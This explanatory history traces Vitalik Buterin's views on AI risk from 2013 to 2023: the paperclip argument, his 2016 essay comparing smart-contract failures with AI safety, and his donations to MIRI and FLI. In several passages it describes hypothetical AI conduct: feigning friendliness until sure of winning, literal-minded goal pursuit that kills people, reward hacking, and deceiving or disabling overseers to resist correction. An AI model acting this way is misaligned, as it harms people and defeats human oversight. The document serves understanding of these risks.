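# Vitalik Buterin's views on AI risk before "My techno-optimism" (2013–2023)

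## How Buterin met LessWrong's ideas, 2013 to 2015

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer and writer who invented Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. He began writing about Bitcoin in 2011 and co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* the same year. In early 2013 he left the University of Waterloo to write code full-time, and that November, aged nineteen, he wrote the white paper that proposed Ethereum. The network went online in July 2015.

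Bitcoin and Ethereum each run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and update by fixed rules, so no bank or company controls it. Bitcoin's ledger records how many coins each account holds. Ethereum's has a built-in programming language, which anyone can use to add a "smart contract", a program that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Buterin thought such programs could run whole organisations. In a public conversation with the writer Sam Frank in December 2014, published as *Decentralized Autonomous Society*, he described a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, as an organisation managed by an algorithm instead of a few people, with the power to hire and fire. He counted Bitcoin as a partial DAO because its code automatically pays the people who keep the network secure. Cryptoeconomics is the design of such systems, which use cryptography and payments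 to get self-interested participants to behave as the designers intend.

LessWrong is a web forum on reasoning, decision theory and the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded it in 2009 around a long series of his blog posts called the Sequences. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very powerful AI safe.

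On 27 November 2023 Buterin published "My techno-optimism", an essay proposing "d/acc", a programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) described the essay as joining ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin had by then been reading about dangerous AI for ten years, and his writing from those years is the best guide to which of the essay's ideas were new to him.

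### The paperclip maximizer

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outside review written before the institute was renamed MIRI, summarises MIRI's case. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build a superintelligence, a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. Because it will be far more capable than people, it will be able to reshape the world to that end, and nobody will be able to stop it. What happens then depends on whether the rule fits what humans want. LessWrong uses the term "unfriendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, and the problem of making an AI pursue what people actually intend is now called alignment.

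The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Human bodies consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so the machine would have reason to kill everyone even if it hated no one. In a 2016 version of the argument on the economics site Econlib, the machine would also have reason to improve itself, gather resources and convince its programmers that it was friendly until it was nearly certain of winning. If that is right, good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of safety. If the machine won, the result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

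Many people who knew the argument doubted it. In *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a *Harper's* report on the circles around LessWrong and Silicon Valley, Frank noted that AI researchers did not agree that a machine could improve itself explosively, or that a heroic team of rationalists was the best defence if it could. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers with 1,636 respondents, unfriendly AI ranked third among the catastrophes they thought likeliest to kill at least 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. Someone could therefore read the forum closely in those years, and like it, without considering AI the most important risk.

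### Skynet jokes and serious reading

Buterin's earliest known public mention of a hostile AI came on 26 January 2014, when he unveiled Ethereum at a Bitcoin conference in Miami. He listed things people might build with it, from crop insurance to DAOs, and left the podium with the words "And perhaps maybe even Skynet", referring to the military AI in the *Terminator* films that sets out to exterminate humanity. Hack Curio's *Decentralized Apps, Plus the Skynet Armageddon* leaves open whether he was joking. Nathan Schneider's introduction to *Proof of Stake* (2022), a collection of Buterin's essays, treats it as a joke that he would repeat and that "bore a warning".

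The warning may be Schneider's more than Buterin's. An edited copy of the white paper, *Ethereum*, has the same reference in a passage on universality, the principle that the platform should have no special features and should let people program whatever they like. A "full-scale Daemon or Skynet" might take a few thousand interlocking contracts, the passage runs, but nothing stops anyone from trying. In that setting Skynet is a boast about how general the system is. (The copy includes later revisions, so the line need not date from 2013.)

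At an Ethereum meetup in New York in February 2014, a young man asked in earnest how much "Skynet risk" there was. Harper's reported an answer from Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer on the project, but none from Buterin. Mohan expected that there would be thousands of DAOs, which would then merge with and acquire one another for profit. He doubted that they would become Skynet, and suggested that programmers could always add a line telling the code to exit if they did.

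Frank met Buterin at Harvard the following month. By then Buterin had read through the Sequences, and the previous October he had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long serial novel in which Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard. "That was a really good book," he told Frank. He said only that Skynet was "a fun joke." Later, while posing for a photograph, he brought Skynet up again and put on mirrored sunglasses.

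This is the best evidence of early contact, but it is narrow. Liking the novel may not mean much, since its readers came for the wizardry and the lessons in scientific thinking. The Sequences are stronger evidence, because Yudkowsky wrote them partly to lead lay readers to his theory of friendly AI, and nobody could get through them without encountering it. Frank doesn't say whether Buterin believed the theory in 2014. Buterin read the novel a month before he wrote the white paper, but nothing besides the timing connects the two.

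At Harvard, Frank told Buterin that it was naive to expect mathematics and markets to solve the problem of politics. Buterin replied that the real naivety was trusting corruptible people and opaque institutions, and that it was better to write our values into code. Someone who had just read the Sequences might have hesitated to say this, since a paperclip maximizer does exactly what its code specifies. Buterin had contracts and voting rules in mind, which are far less powerful than a superintelligence, so he was not contradicting Yudkowsky, but he does not seem to have been worrying about the same problem.

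His technical writing from these months gives the same impression. At the end of 2013, in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, Buterin already described "automatons" that live on the internet and can both think and hold capital. The following May, in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin (2014) ranked autonomous agents by intelligence. A computer virus is near the bottom. Higher up is a cloud-computing service that earns money, rents more servers and copies itself onto them. A better version searches the web for new providers, and a still better one upgrades its own software. Second from the top is an agent that can discover and enter new industries, and at the top is full artificial intelligence, "the dream of science fiction".

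A LessWrong reader would have recognised this ladder as a description of how an AI might escape control, but Buterin discusses it as an engineering challenge. He explains that autonomous agents are hard to build because the world is hostile to *them*. For example, a dishonest hosting company might find the copies and replace them with cheating ones. He distinguishes DAOs from AIs to clarify terminology, not to make a claim about safety. An AI is completely autonomous, whereas a DAO needs people to do the tasks it cannot do itself, which he sums up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges".

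### What he wanted from LessWrong

By the end of 2014, Buterin was recommending LessWrong to his colleagues. In *On Silos*, Buterin (2014) responded to people who wanted all cryptocurrency projects to unite under Bitcoin. He argued that projects split because their builders disagree, and he listed eleven of his own opinions to show how much. One was that the cryptocurrency community's main academic weakness was in economics and philosophy, not advanced computer science. He added that "we should reach out to" LessWrong more. None of the eleven opinions concerns AI, but this is weak evidence of indifference because the list was about cryptocurrency. He seems to have wanted LessWrong's help with economics and game theory, which he discussed in the sentence just before the recommendation.

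Three weeks later Buterin used some of it in *Superrationality and DAOs* (2015), where he asked why any organisation would bind itself to public code that its competitors can read. He warned at the start that the post contained "crazy ideas" which he did not necessarily think more likely than not to be correct. His answer starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. For his example he borrowed what he called Yudkowsky's "rather deranged version".

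Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only "substance S" can cure it. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a strange AI from another dimension. The AI cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it can use the substance to make them. The two sides have never met and will not meet again. Each has one chance to grab extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

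| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips |
| **AI defects** | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

For the humans, defecting saves three billion people instead of two billion if the AI cooperates, and one billion instead of none if the AI defects. Either way, defecting saves a billion more lives, which no paperclip in another universe could outweigh. The AI places no value on human life and gains one extra paperclip by defecting, whatever the humans do. So both defect and end with one billion lives and one paperclip, when they could have had two billion lives and two paperclips by cooperating. Buterin remarks that a god with power over both universes could enforce a contract between them, but the story has no such god.

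The paperclip maximizer here is a character in a game, who lives in another universe and threatens nobody. Buterin does not say how likely such a machine is or when it might exist, and he draws a lesson about how two parties with nothing in common might cooperate. The passage shows that he knew the LessWrong example well enough to use it, but it is very weak evidence that he feared such an AI in January 2015.

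### Agents that can read each other

Buterin's solution to the dilemma starts with an argument from the economist David Friedman that people's faces and habits reveal some of what they are thinking. An honest person only has to act naturally, while a dishonest one has to work out both what to do and how an honest person would look while doing it, which most people do badly. Honesty can therefore be the better choice even for a selfish person. In the strategy Buterin builds on this argument, a player tries to determine whether the other player is virtuous, meaning that they follow the same strategy, then cooperates if so and defects if not. Two virtuous players will then cooperate, and a virtuous player will not be fooled by a cheat. He calls this superrationality and says that the virtuous player does at least as well as the cheat in every case.

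That last claim requires players to tell without error whether others are virtuous. Suppose virtuous players recognise one another nine times in ten and mistake a cheat for a virtuous player one time in ten. With the paperclip payoffs above, a virtuous player who meets another virtuous player can expect 1.9, while a cheat who meets one can expect 1.2. Against a cheat, a virtuous player can expect 0.9 and another cheat 1. Virtuous players still do better on average as long as they make up more than one player in eight, but they no longer do better against every opponent. Buterin partly concedes this when he names sociopaths, who fake friendliness convincingly, as the main defect of the system among humans.

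Buterin adds that companies are harder to read than people, because one department can produce the friendly public image while another does the dirty work, possibly without the first knowing. By contrast, outsiders can inspect a DAO's entire decision procedure. They cannot inspect the people taking part, but he thinks the code can commit the organisation to an objective regardless of who they are. His example is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by prediction market. Buterin writes that a futarchy that maximises average human lifespan will behave very differently from one that maximises paperclips, even if exactly the same people run it.

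This second mention of paperclips is closer to Yudkowsky's concern than the first. It rests on the idea that a system's objective can govern what it does, regardless of the character of the people inside it. Yudkowsky found this alarming, but Buterin in 2015 saw it as a selling point, because strangers can trust an organisation with a fixed and visible objective.

Buterin admitted two limits. First, the DAOs that seemed feasible at the time could adjust only a few of their own parameters and relied on outsiders for upgrades. The interesting kind, which could make arbitrary decisions and trade superrationally with one another, did not yet exist. Second, the scheme does not help with public goods, because it works by shutting untrustworthy parties out of a circle of trust, and nobody can be shut out of a public good. If Bob gives $1,000 to Bitcoin development and each of 100,000 users gains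 $10, society is $999,000 better off but Bob is $990 worse off, even if everyone's intentions are easy to read. Superrationality can, however, help with hidden information, as when a seller knows that her lemons are bad and the buyer does not.

### The reply from LessWrong

Within a week, somebody had posted the essay on LessWrong, where a reader raised an issue Buterin had not addressed. The reader thought an advanced DAO of the sort Buterin imagined could plausibly become an uncontrolled "seed AI", one that starts small and improves itself, so Yudkowsky and his colleagues might not share Buterin's enthusiasm. Another reader disagreed, arguing that blockchains are slow and that DAOs would make decisions by voting or prediction markets, much as existing institutions do or could. That reader thought a DAO was not much more likely than a bank or government to turn into a seed AI.

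One commenter replied that the blockchain's slowness offers little protection. A DAO could take advice from a fast computer elsewhere and check it with little computation by using cryptographic proofs, keeping only the final decision and the money on the blockchain. Its decision procedure could in principle be anything. But the commenter also said they were much more optimistic about unfriendly AI than MIRI was, and recommended investigating DAOs as a route to machine intelligence, without calling them dangerous.

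Buterin's own writing partly supports each side. He had written in May 2014 that a DAO always needs people at its edges, and if that is right, the comparison with a bank is fair. The DAOs he hoped for in January 2015 are harder to dismiss, because he wanted them to be able to make arbitrary decisions, which could include taking orders from a machine.

Buterin did comment on LessWrong that winter, in a thread about another of his ideas. *The P + epsilon Attack* (DanielVarga, 2015) describes his way to corrupt a vote with a bribe that never has to be paid. The attacker makes a binding promise to compensate everyone who votes their way, but only if their side loses. Voting with the attacker then looks like the better choice whatever happens, so everybody does it, the attacker's side wins and no bribe is owed. DanielVarga objected that superrationality works best among exact copies, and that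 real players know far less about how the others reason. Buterin's two comments in the thread deal with incentives and voting probabilities, and neither mentions AI. In one, he explains that he analyses protocols on the deliberately harsh assumption that all the hostile parties are colluding. By July 2016 he was writing about AI risk directly, in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*.

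## AI safety and blockchains as one problem, 2016 to 2019

A theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, seems to have prompted Buterin to write about AI risk in the summer of 2016. The fund had raised more than $150 million that May. It had no managers; members would vote on which projects to back, and a smart contract would pay out the money. Buterin told the investor Eric Weinstein in The Portal's *The Ethereal Prince and His Virtual Machine* (2019) that he had expected the fund to raise perhaps $5 million and grew apprehensive once it passed $50 million.

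On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund. Members who wanted to leave could call a "split" function, which moved their share into a new "child DAO". The attacker called the function again before the first call had finished, and so collected the same share many times, as Buterin (2016) explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. The attacker moved about $53 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, out of the fund this way, according to Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer-security blog.

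Some people disputed that this was theft. Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter whose writer claimed to be the attacker and to have only used a "feature" of the contract. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) also questioned whether the word "hack" applied, because the code was the only written account of what the fund was supposed to do.

Two days after the attack, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, argued that theft from a smart contract is by definition a gap between implementation and intent. If the two were identical, a "theft" would be a donation. Ruling out theft would therefore require someone to state the intent in full, which he thought nobody could do. He credited this idea to friendly-AI researchers, who call it "complexity of value". People want so many things, with so many exceptions, that any attempt to list them all will miss some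 corner case.

Buterin argued that a superintelligent AI would consider every possible strategy, including those nobody had thought of. If it were told to cure cancer, it would get 99.99 per cent of the way with molecular biology, then notice that it could reach 100 per cent by wiping out humanity with a nuclear war or a pandemic. If it were told not to kill anyone, it would freeze everyone instead, reasoning that this isn't technically killing because it could wake them up if it wanted to.

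Buterin had presented a fixed, visible objective as a reason to trust a DAO. Eighteen months later, a DAO's members lost a third of their money when its contract did exactly what its code specified. He still wanted to build DAOs, but he had started to describe their main weakness in AI safety terms.

### The essay of 4 July

Buterin generalized the comparison in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. He thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to MIRI, for early comments. He begins by observing that people who worry about existential risk had recently taken an interest in blockchains. Tallinn, for instance, had proposed using them to solve global coordination problems, and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle was interested in how DAOs might govern. Buterin asks whether computer geeks are simply drifting from one geeky subject to another, and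 answers that the two fields share a problem. Researchers in both are trying to regulate a smart, complex and unpredictable system with "a very simple and dumb system" that is inflexible once it exists.

In AI research, the simple system is the utility function. An AI told to cure cancer may conclude that the most reliable cure is to kill everyone first. That would satisfy the function as written but not the intent behind it, a failure that AI safety researchers call edge instantiation.

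On a blockchain, the simple system is the protocol, and the smart agents are the people and companies who use it. Ethereum must reward those who maintain its ledger so that they keep extending a single consistent history, although they are free to make any side deals they like. Augur, a prediction market, has to settle bets about real-world events that its code cannot observe. Two years later Buterin gave the economist Tyler Cowen a neat example in Conversations with Tyler's *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything* (2018). A protocol cannot make bribery illegal, because there is no simple definition of a bribe and the parties can always pay each other somewhere else. (AI risk did not come up in that conversation.)

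In the essay, Buterin describes AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. He grants that the problems are "certainly different" but thinks the similarities are worth taking seriously.

An IQ of 6,000 has no literal meaning, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. The comparison does omit the programmers, however. A smart contract may have an IQ of 5, but its programmers have an IQ of 150 and can replace it when it fails. In the AI case, people are the weaker party and have nobody cleverer behind them. The "dumb system" also changes from a utility function, when Buterin states the problem, to the human overseers, when he compares IQs. People are slow next to a superintelligence, but unlike a fixed function, they can change their minds.

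### Delay, and what it needs in order to work

Buterin thought cryptoeconomics had already found some partial remedies that AI researchers could use. One, which he called "highly underappreciated", was to slow everything down, and he used The DAO as his example.

The stolen ether went into a child DAO, whose rules blocked withdrawals for several weeks. Within ten days, friendly hackers had used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's users argued over whether to accept what the code had allowed or to adopt a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that would take the ether back. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, roughly 85 per cent of miners (the operators whose computers then ran the network) were working under the new rules. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers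 had secured, had moved into a contract that paid refunds.

Buterin told Weinstein that the fork would have been practically impossible without the wait. Announcing it would have warned the attacker, who could have moved the ether to a new address each time the developers targeted the old one. On the day of the attack, Buterin had said the wait would be at least about 27 days. In the 2019 interview he remembered 35, which fits better with a rescue on day 33.

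He also told Weinstein that the delay was "a random quirk of fate" and that nobody had intended it as protection. The 2016 essay leaves this out and presents the delay as an example of a governance rule that worked. In June, however, Buterin had already pointed to a deliberate version. MakerDAO, a project to create a stable digital currency, planned to delay every change in its governance so that unhappy token holders would have time to sell.

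Still, the rescue depended on more than time. Everybody could see the theft on a public ledger, the thief could not withdraw the ether, and enough people agreed on what to do. The AI in the paperclip argument would hide the danger by seeming friendly, and a month's delay is of little use to overseers who see nothing wrong.

### Limited overseers, proofs and separate teams

Some DAO developers were planning to appoint curators with enough power to rescue a fund from an attack, but not enough to do more than moderate damage if they turned dishonest. Buterin compares this with research on "safe interruptibility", or how to build an AI that people can reliably interrupt. The two are similar, but limiting the curators' powers protects the fund's members from the curators, while an AI's overseers also have to deal with a system that may be able to deceive or outmanoeuvre them.

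Formal verification uses one computer program to prove that another has some stated property. Buterin did not think it could prove a contract honest or fair. For example, a proof that nobody can steal 10,000 ether from a DAO would have to distinguish a payment that members approved because the recipient had done valuable work from one they were tricked into approving, which would require a definition of trickery. By the time somebody has listed every such condition, he remarked in June, the list might have a bug. A proof can establish narrower properties, such as that a certain action always takes at least seven days, or that a vote by the curators blocks it for 48 hours. In AI, he suggested, similar proofs might catch simple bugs in a reward function that would assign an extremely high value to some unintended behaviour.

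This is a modest claim, and it helps little with the cancer example. There the machine contains no bug. Its instructions are wrong.

Buterin called decentralization itself the biggest lesson: separate teams should build the same pieces independently, so that one team's oversight does not spread through the whole system. Ethereum already had independently built versions of its software in Go, Java and Rust. All of them had still processed the attacker's withdrawals, because the flaw was in The DAO's contract and each version ran that contract correctly. In his February 2017 essay *The Meaning of Decentralization*, Buterin warned that redundancy is often "far less of a panacea" than simple models predict, because supposedly independent parts can fail together for the same reason.

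He thought ideas could also go in the other direction. Besides superrationality, he mentioned the "values handshake" from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which two agents who can read each other's code agree to pursue the average of their goals. The essay shows that Buterin took the field's central problem seriously, but it gives no probability of an AI catastrophe and no date for superintelligence, so it doesn't show how worried he was.

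### The gift of December 2017

Buterin's first known gift to AI safety was ether worth $763,970, which MIRI reported receiving toward the end of its December 2017 fundraiser. It was the campaign's largest gift, about 30 per cent of the $2,504,625 that 358 donors contributed, and MIRI's third-largest single contribution up to then.

Some summary sites report that he gave MIRI $2.4 million in 2017, which cannot be right if MIRI's accounts are. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his total giving as $5,411,216 by November 2021. According to MIRI, $4,378,159 of that came in one gift in May 2021, which leaves $1,033,057 for all his other gifts. That is enough to include the smaller figure for 2017 but not $2.4 million.

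Buterin's gift of three-quarters of a million dollars to MIRI is a stronger sign of concern about AI than an essay. But cryptocurrency prices were near a peak, and 66 per cent of the fundraiser's money came in cryptocurrency, so he was one of several holders who suddenly had the money to give generously. The gift also doesn't show that he shared MIRI's view of how an AI disaster would happen.

### What he thought of MIRI's approach

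In an interview published on 3 September 2019, Buterin explained his view to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. He thought MIRI was the only AI risk organisation he had funded so far. He described the standard worry, that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone while solving some other problem, as "plausible enough to be concerned about". He was glad that a group was already working on it, because the larger number of people who would worry about it later could build on the group's research.

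Wiblin described two schools of thought. Researchers at MIRI tended to expect advanced AI to differ greatly from the machine learning of the day, and they were preparing the theory for aligning it. Others started from existing systems and tried to make those safer. Buterin thought both were important, but that theory was limited without something concrete to work with. He said it implicitly relied on future AIs having utility functions, which they might not have. People might instead "keep on improving GPT-2", OpenAI's text-predicting program of that year, until it predicted human actions well enough to act like a person, and then a bit better than that.

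This was a major revision of his 2016 essay, which had described defining a utility function as a major part of the AI problem. The cancer example also depends on the machine having such a function. A program that imitates people might be dangerous for other reasons, but it would not have been given a short written goal to carry out literally. His guess about GPT-2 was good, since the chatbots of the following years grew out of text prediction. However, their developers also train them with scored rewards, so the worry about badly chosen objectives still applies to part of the process.

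Buterin, who had just described himself as a pluralist, did not conclude that MIRI was wasting its time. He called himself "hardcore" about hedging bets across several approaches. Asked when general AI might arrive, he gave no date, but suggested comparing the progress from computers winning at chess, twenty years earlier, to their winning at Go and recognising images with the progress still needed.

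When Wiblin put the chance of an existential catastrophe at more than 10 per cent and less than 90, Buterin replied, "That seems about right." The range covers every cause, not only AI, and is so wide that it hardly counts as an early p(doom), the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. But his reply does show that the subject was more than a curiosity to him.

### The analogy three years on

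Wiblin also asked about the 2016 essay. Buterin still thought that AI safety and cryptoeconomics were both "using dumb systems to control smart systems", but he now said that AI safety was in many ways the harder version. It may have to deal with a single agent, while cryptoeconomics deals with a set of them. Events could also move much faster and be harder to stop once they started going wrong.

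Each of these differences removes something that saved The DAO's money. The friendly hackers were as capable as the attacker and used the same exploit, but there may be no equally capable defender against a single superintelligence. The users had 33 days to argue, which was enough because the attacker thought at the same speed as they did. A much faster mind could use a month of enforced waiting far better than its overseers. Most miners could adopt new rules without the attacker stopping them, whereas a powerful AI might persuade, deceive or disable the people who wanted to change its code.

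Buterin mentioned that the fields still had one technique in common, setting smart agents against each other and letting competition produce good results. This would work on AIs only if there were several of them and they did not cooperate, since AIs that collude would amount to a single opponent. That is a generous assumption by Buterin's own standards, because when he analysed voting schemes in 2015, he assumed that all the hostile parties were colluding.

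The analogy is more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. Code can fail to do what its author intended in both smart contracts and AI, for the same reason. But the proposed solutions assume an opponent whom people can watch, outnumber and outvote, so they are more promising for weak AI systems than for the superintelligence in the essay.

### Why he stayed in crypto

Wiblin asked Buterin whether he might work on AI risk himself if it was so important. Buterin said he potentially might, but he distinguished what he worked on from the most important problem in the world. He said blockchains needed cryptography and economics, which he was good at, while AI safety involved game theory of "a different flavor", and he would need time before he could contribute much. His advice to others choosing between the fields was that both were valuable and the choice depended on a person's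 skills. But he added that none of the benefits of blockchains would matter "if the world gets blown up by an AI".

The argument from skills is reasonable when applied to one person's working hours, but it does not apply to donations, which require no retraining. By 2019 Buterin had already donated to AI safety work.

Buterin also seems to have followed the field from some distance. He suggested issuing tokens to people who contribute to a public good that the world will only value later, such as AI research, so that future governments could reward them by buying the tokens. Wiblin said this was almost exactly Paul Christiano's idea of impact certificates and asked whether Buterin knew Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers of the time. Buterin answered "No," though he may have meant only that they had never met.

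### Disasters with and without a way back

Asked which threats people underrate, Buterin said that AI risk was very scary but that those who studied existential risk already rated it that way. He called nuclear risk "way overrated by the general public". He thought a nuclear war might kill a billion people, many through the collapse of supply chains rather than the explosions, but that humanity could recover within a couple of decades. In his view, a catastrophe that killed all 7.6 billion would be far worse, because it would also prevent everything humanity might do afterwards, including reaching the stars.

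Wiblin raised the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and cause famine, and asked whether it might kill far more than a billion people. Buterin thought it manageable because people know how to warm the Earth, and joked that they had done "a great job of that" over the last century. But that warming was far too slow to help if the next year's harvest failed. His other argument was more convincing: survivors of a slower disaster could organise against it, but people would have no chance to do so if something killed everyone quickly.

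Wiblin then asked whether a war might be only the "first trip on the stairs", with the breakdown of international peace leading to worse. Buterin replied that he had learned otherwise from cryptocurrency price charts. When things go badly, people overestimate how long the decline will last, but "there is a bottom", and recovery from it can be quick. The analogy is weak because some currencies fall to nothing and stay there. Those that recover have buyers in an outside world that is still intact, and there would be no such outside world after a global war.

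A narrower version of his main point still holds despite these objections. If recovery from nuclear war is only likely and recovery from extinction is impossible, someone who cares about the distant future should worry more about extinction than about an equally likely nuclear war. But he gave no probability for either event, and nuclear war could be the greater danger if it were sufficiently more likely. The public might also care mainly about people alive today, in which case it isn't obvious that they overrate the danger of a war that kills a billion.

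Biological weapons worried him more, because they might become cheap. A nuclear weapon would probably still cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but he could imagine people one day making a pathogen with something like a 3D printer. If that got really bad, he saw only two stable outcomes. Either a totalitarian world government would inspect all advanced technological supply chains, or people would stop living in cities.

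Buterin had calculated that spreading 7.6 billion people evenly over 150 million square kilometres of land would give 51 per square kilometre. At that density, he said, nuclear bombs would be a less cost-efficient way to kill than "hiring samurai to run around with swords". A disease would also have to travel further between victims, though he conceded that later generations of weapons might spread by insect and cross oceans. Wiblin doubted that anyone could coordinate such a move, because people gain so much economically from living close together. Buterin answered that each person would have a private reason to leave. Wiblin said it might take a huge disaster to convince them, and Buterin agreed that there would be panic and broken supply chains in the meantime.

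Vaccines, early detection and cleaner indoor air, which he did not mention, could make cities safer without a world government, so the choice is less stark than he made it sound. He did not apply the dilemma to AI, but he was already looking for a way to survive a dangerous technology without giving one authority control over everyone.

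## Large donations and public warnings, 2021 to 2023

On 12 May 2021 Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, without telling anyone there in advance. The gift was about four times the total he had given MIRI before, including his 2017 donation. The next day, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* announced it alongside an even larger gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, whose tokens MIRI had sold for $15.6 million. The only other contribution larger than Buterin's was a 2020 grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

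Buterin also gave away a huge holding of a much more unusual cryptocurrency. Part of it went to COVID relief in India, and part went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on existential risks, including AI. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. On paper, the FLI gift was worth about 150 times as much as the one to MIRI.

### What the tokens were worth

The currency was Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" that people traded partly as a joke. Its anonymous founder, known as Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and said he had sent half of all the coins to Buterin (Fortune, 2021). Buterin had not asked for them. Ryoshi thought the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin didn't sell.

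On 12 May Buterin announced that he had sent the Indian fund more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other tokens, which Fortune valued at $1.2 billion. The price of Shiba Inu then fell by 33 per cent. The paper value of a large holding is its size multiplied by the coin's market price, which is set by recent sales of comparatively few coins. Nobody can sell the whole holding at that price, because the buyers willing to pay that much soon run out.

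FLI reported $665,882,523 in noncash gifts for 2021, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes data from charities' tax returns. The return does not list the donor, but nearly all of this must have been Buterin's coins. In 2020, FLI received only $481,825 from all its donors, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

Buterin gave his own account in a long post on X on 13 March 2026. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening, where he says people often mention the gift and connect him to FLI's policy work. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* summarises the rest. Buterin expected the bubble to burst soon, so he hurried to exchange some of the coins for ether, which he gave to various causes. He then sent equal amounts of Shiba Inu to the Indian fund and to FLI. Because so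 few people were trading the coin, he expected FLI to raise far less than the paper value, but it raised about $500 million.

FLI's accounts are consistent with Buterin's estimate. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If all of that loss came from selling the coins, the sales brought in at most about $542 million. At the end of the year, FLI held $413 million in cash, savings and securities, plus $124 million in other assets that may have included unsold coins.

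The $666 million figure is therefore a fair estimate of what the coins were worth on the day, and $500 million is a fair estimate of what FLI gained, but neither measures how much Buterin thought he was giving up.

### What FLI did with the money

That June the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million grants programme, about 5 per cent of what Buterin says the institute raised, and credited both him and "the Shiba Inu community". The institute's first example of directly reducing existential risk was making sure that increasingly powerful AI is aligned with humanity's interests. But the programme also covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and ways to improve cooperation between countries.

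The early grants were similarly broad. Of the $13.37 million that FLI gave to other organisations in 2021, the year of the gift, $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for charitable work in support of FLI's mission. Another $3.25 million went to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools". The only grant explicitly for AI was $120,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to The Future Society for advocacy around the European Union's AI Act.

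The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is the spending most closely tied to Buterin's name. It pays a student's tuition and fees for five years, an annual stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows, eight of them from the first class in 2022. When Tegmark introduced that class on 20 July 2022, Buterin thanked the Shiba Inu community and said the fellowships would not have been possible without it, according to CryptoPotato (2022).

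FLI defines the subject of the fellowships narrowly. It includes research on stopping an AI from deceiving its overseers or amassing resources, but not work that only makes self-driving cars less likely to crash. Three of the first fellows, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots with rewards based on people's judgments of their answers. A model trained this way can learn to score well without doing what people wanted, which is close to the problem Buterin had described in 2016.

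Fellows now have to agree to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing the fellowship, they join a company that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers to be racing towards general AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation. In *Finances*, FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, so this condition shouldn't be taken as his opinion of AI companies. FLI has paused the programme and will not take applications in the autumn of 2026.

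Most of the money left FLI's own accounts. In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations and lost $150.8 million on investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, and by the end of 2023 it had only $1.2 million in net assets. Yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025, covering the gap between its income and spending from "funds functioning as an endowment", which a separate body presumably holds. So, whether or not Buterin agreed with FLI's work, his donation was probably still helping to fund it four years after he made it.

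### The gifts as evidence

A donation shows that the donor thought an organisation's work was worth supporting, but not how likely he thinks a disaster is.

The MIRI gift is better evidence of Buterin's view of AI than the far larger one to FLI. MIRI worked on little besides AI risk, he had supported it before, and he gave it ether, which he could easily have sold or given to someone else. But that same week he gave GiveWell about $54 million in ether, twelve times what he gave MIRI. GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, mostly in poor countries. MIRI was small and had just received $15.6 million from another donor, so the ratio isn't a measure of how much he cared about each cause, but it makes it hard to argue that AI had become his overriding concern.

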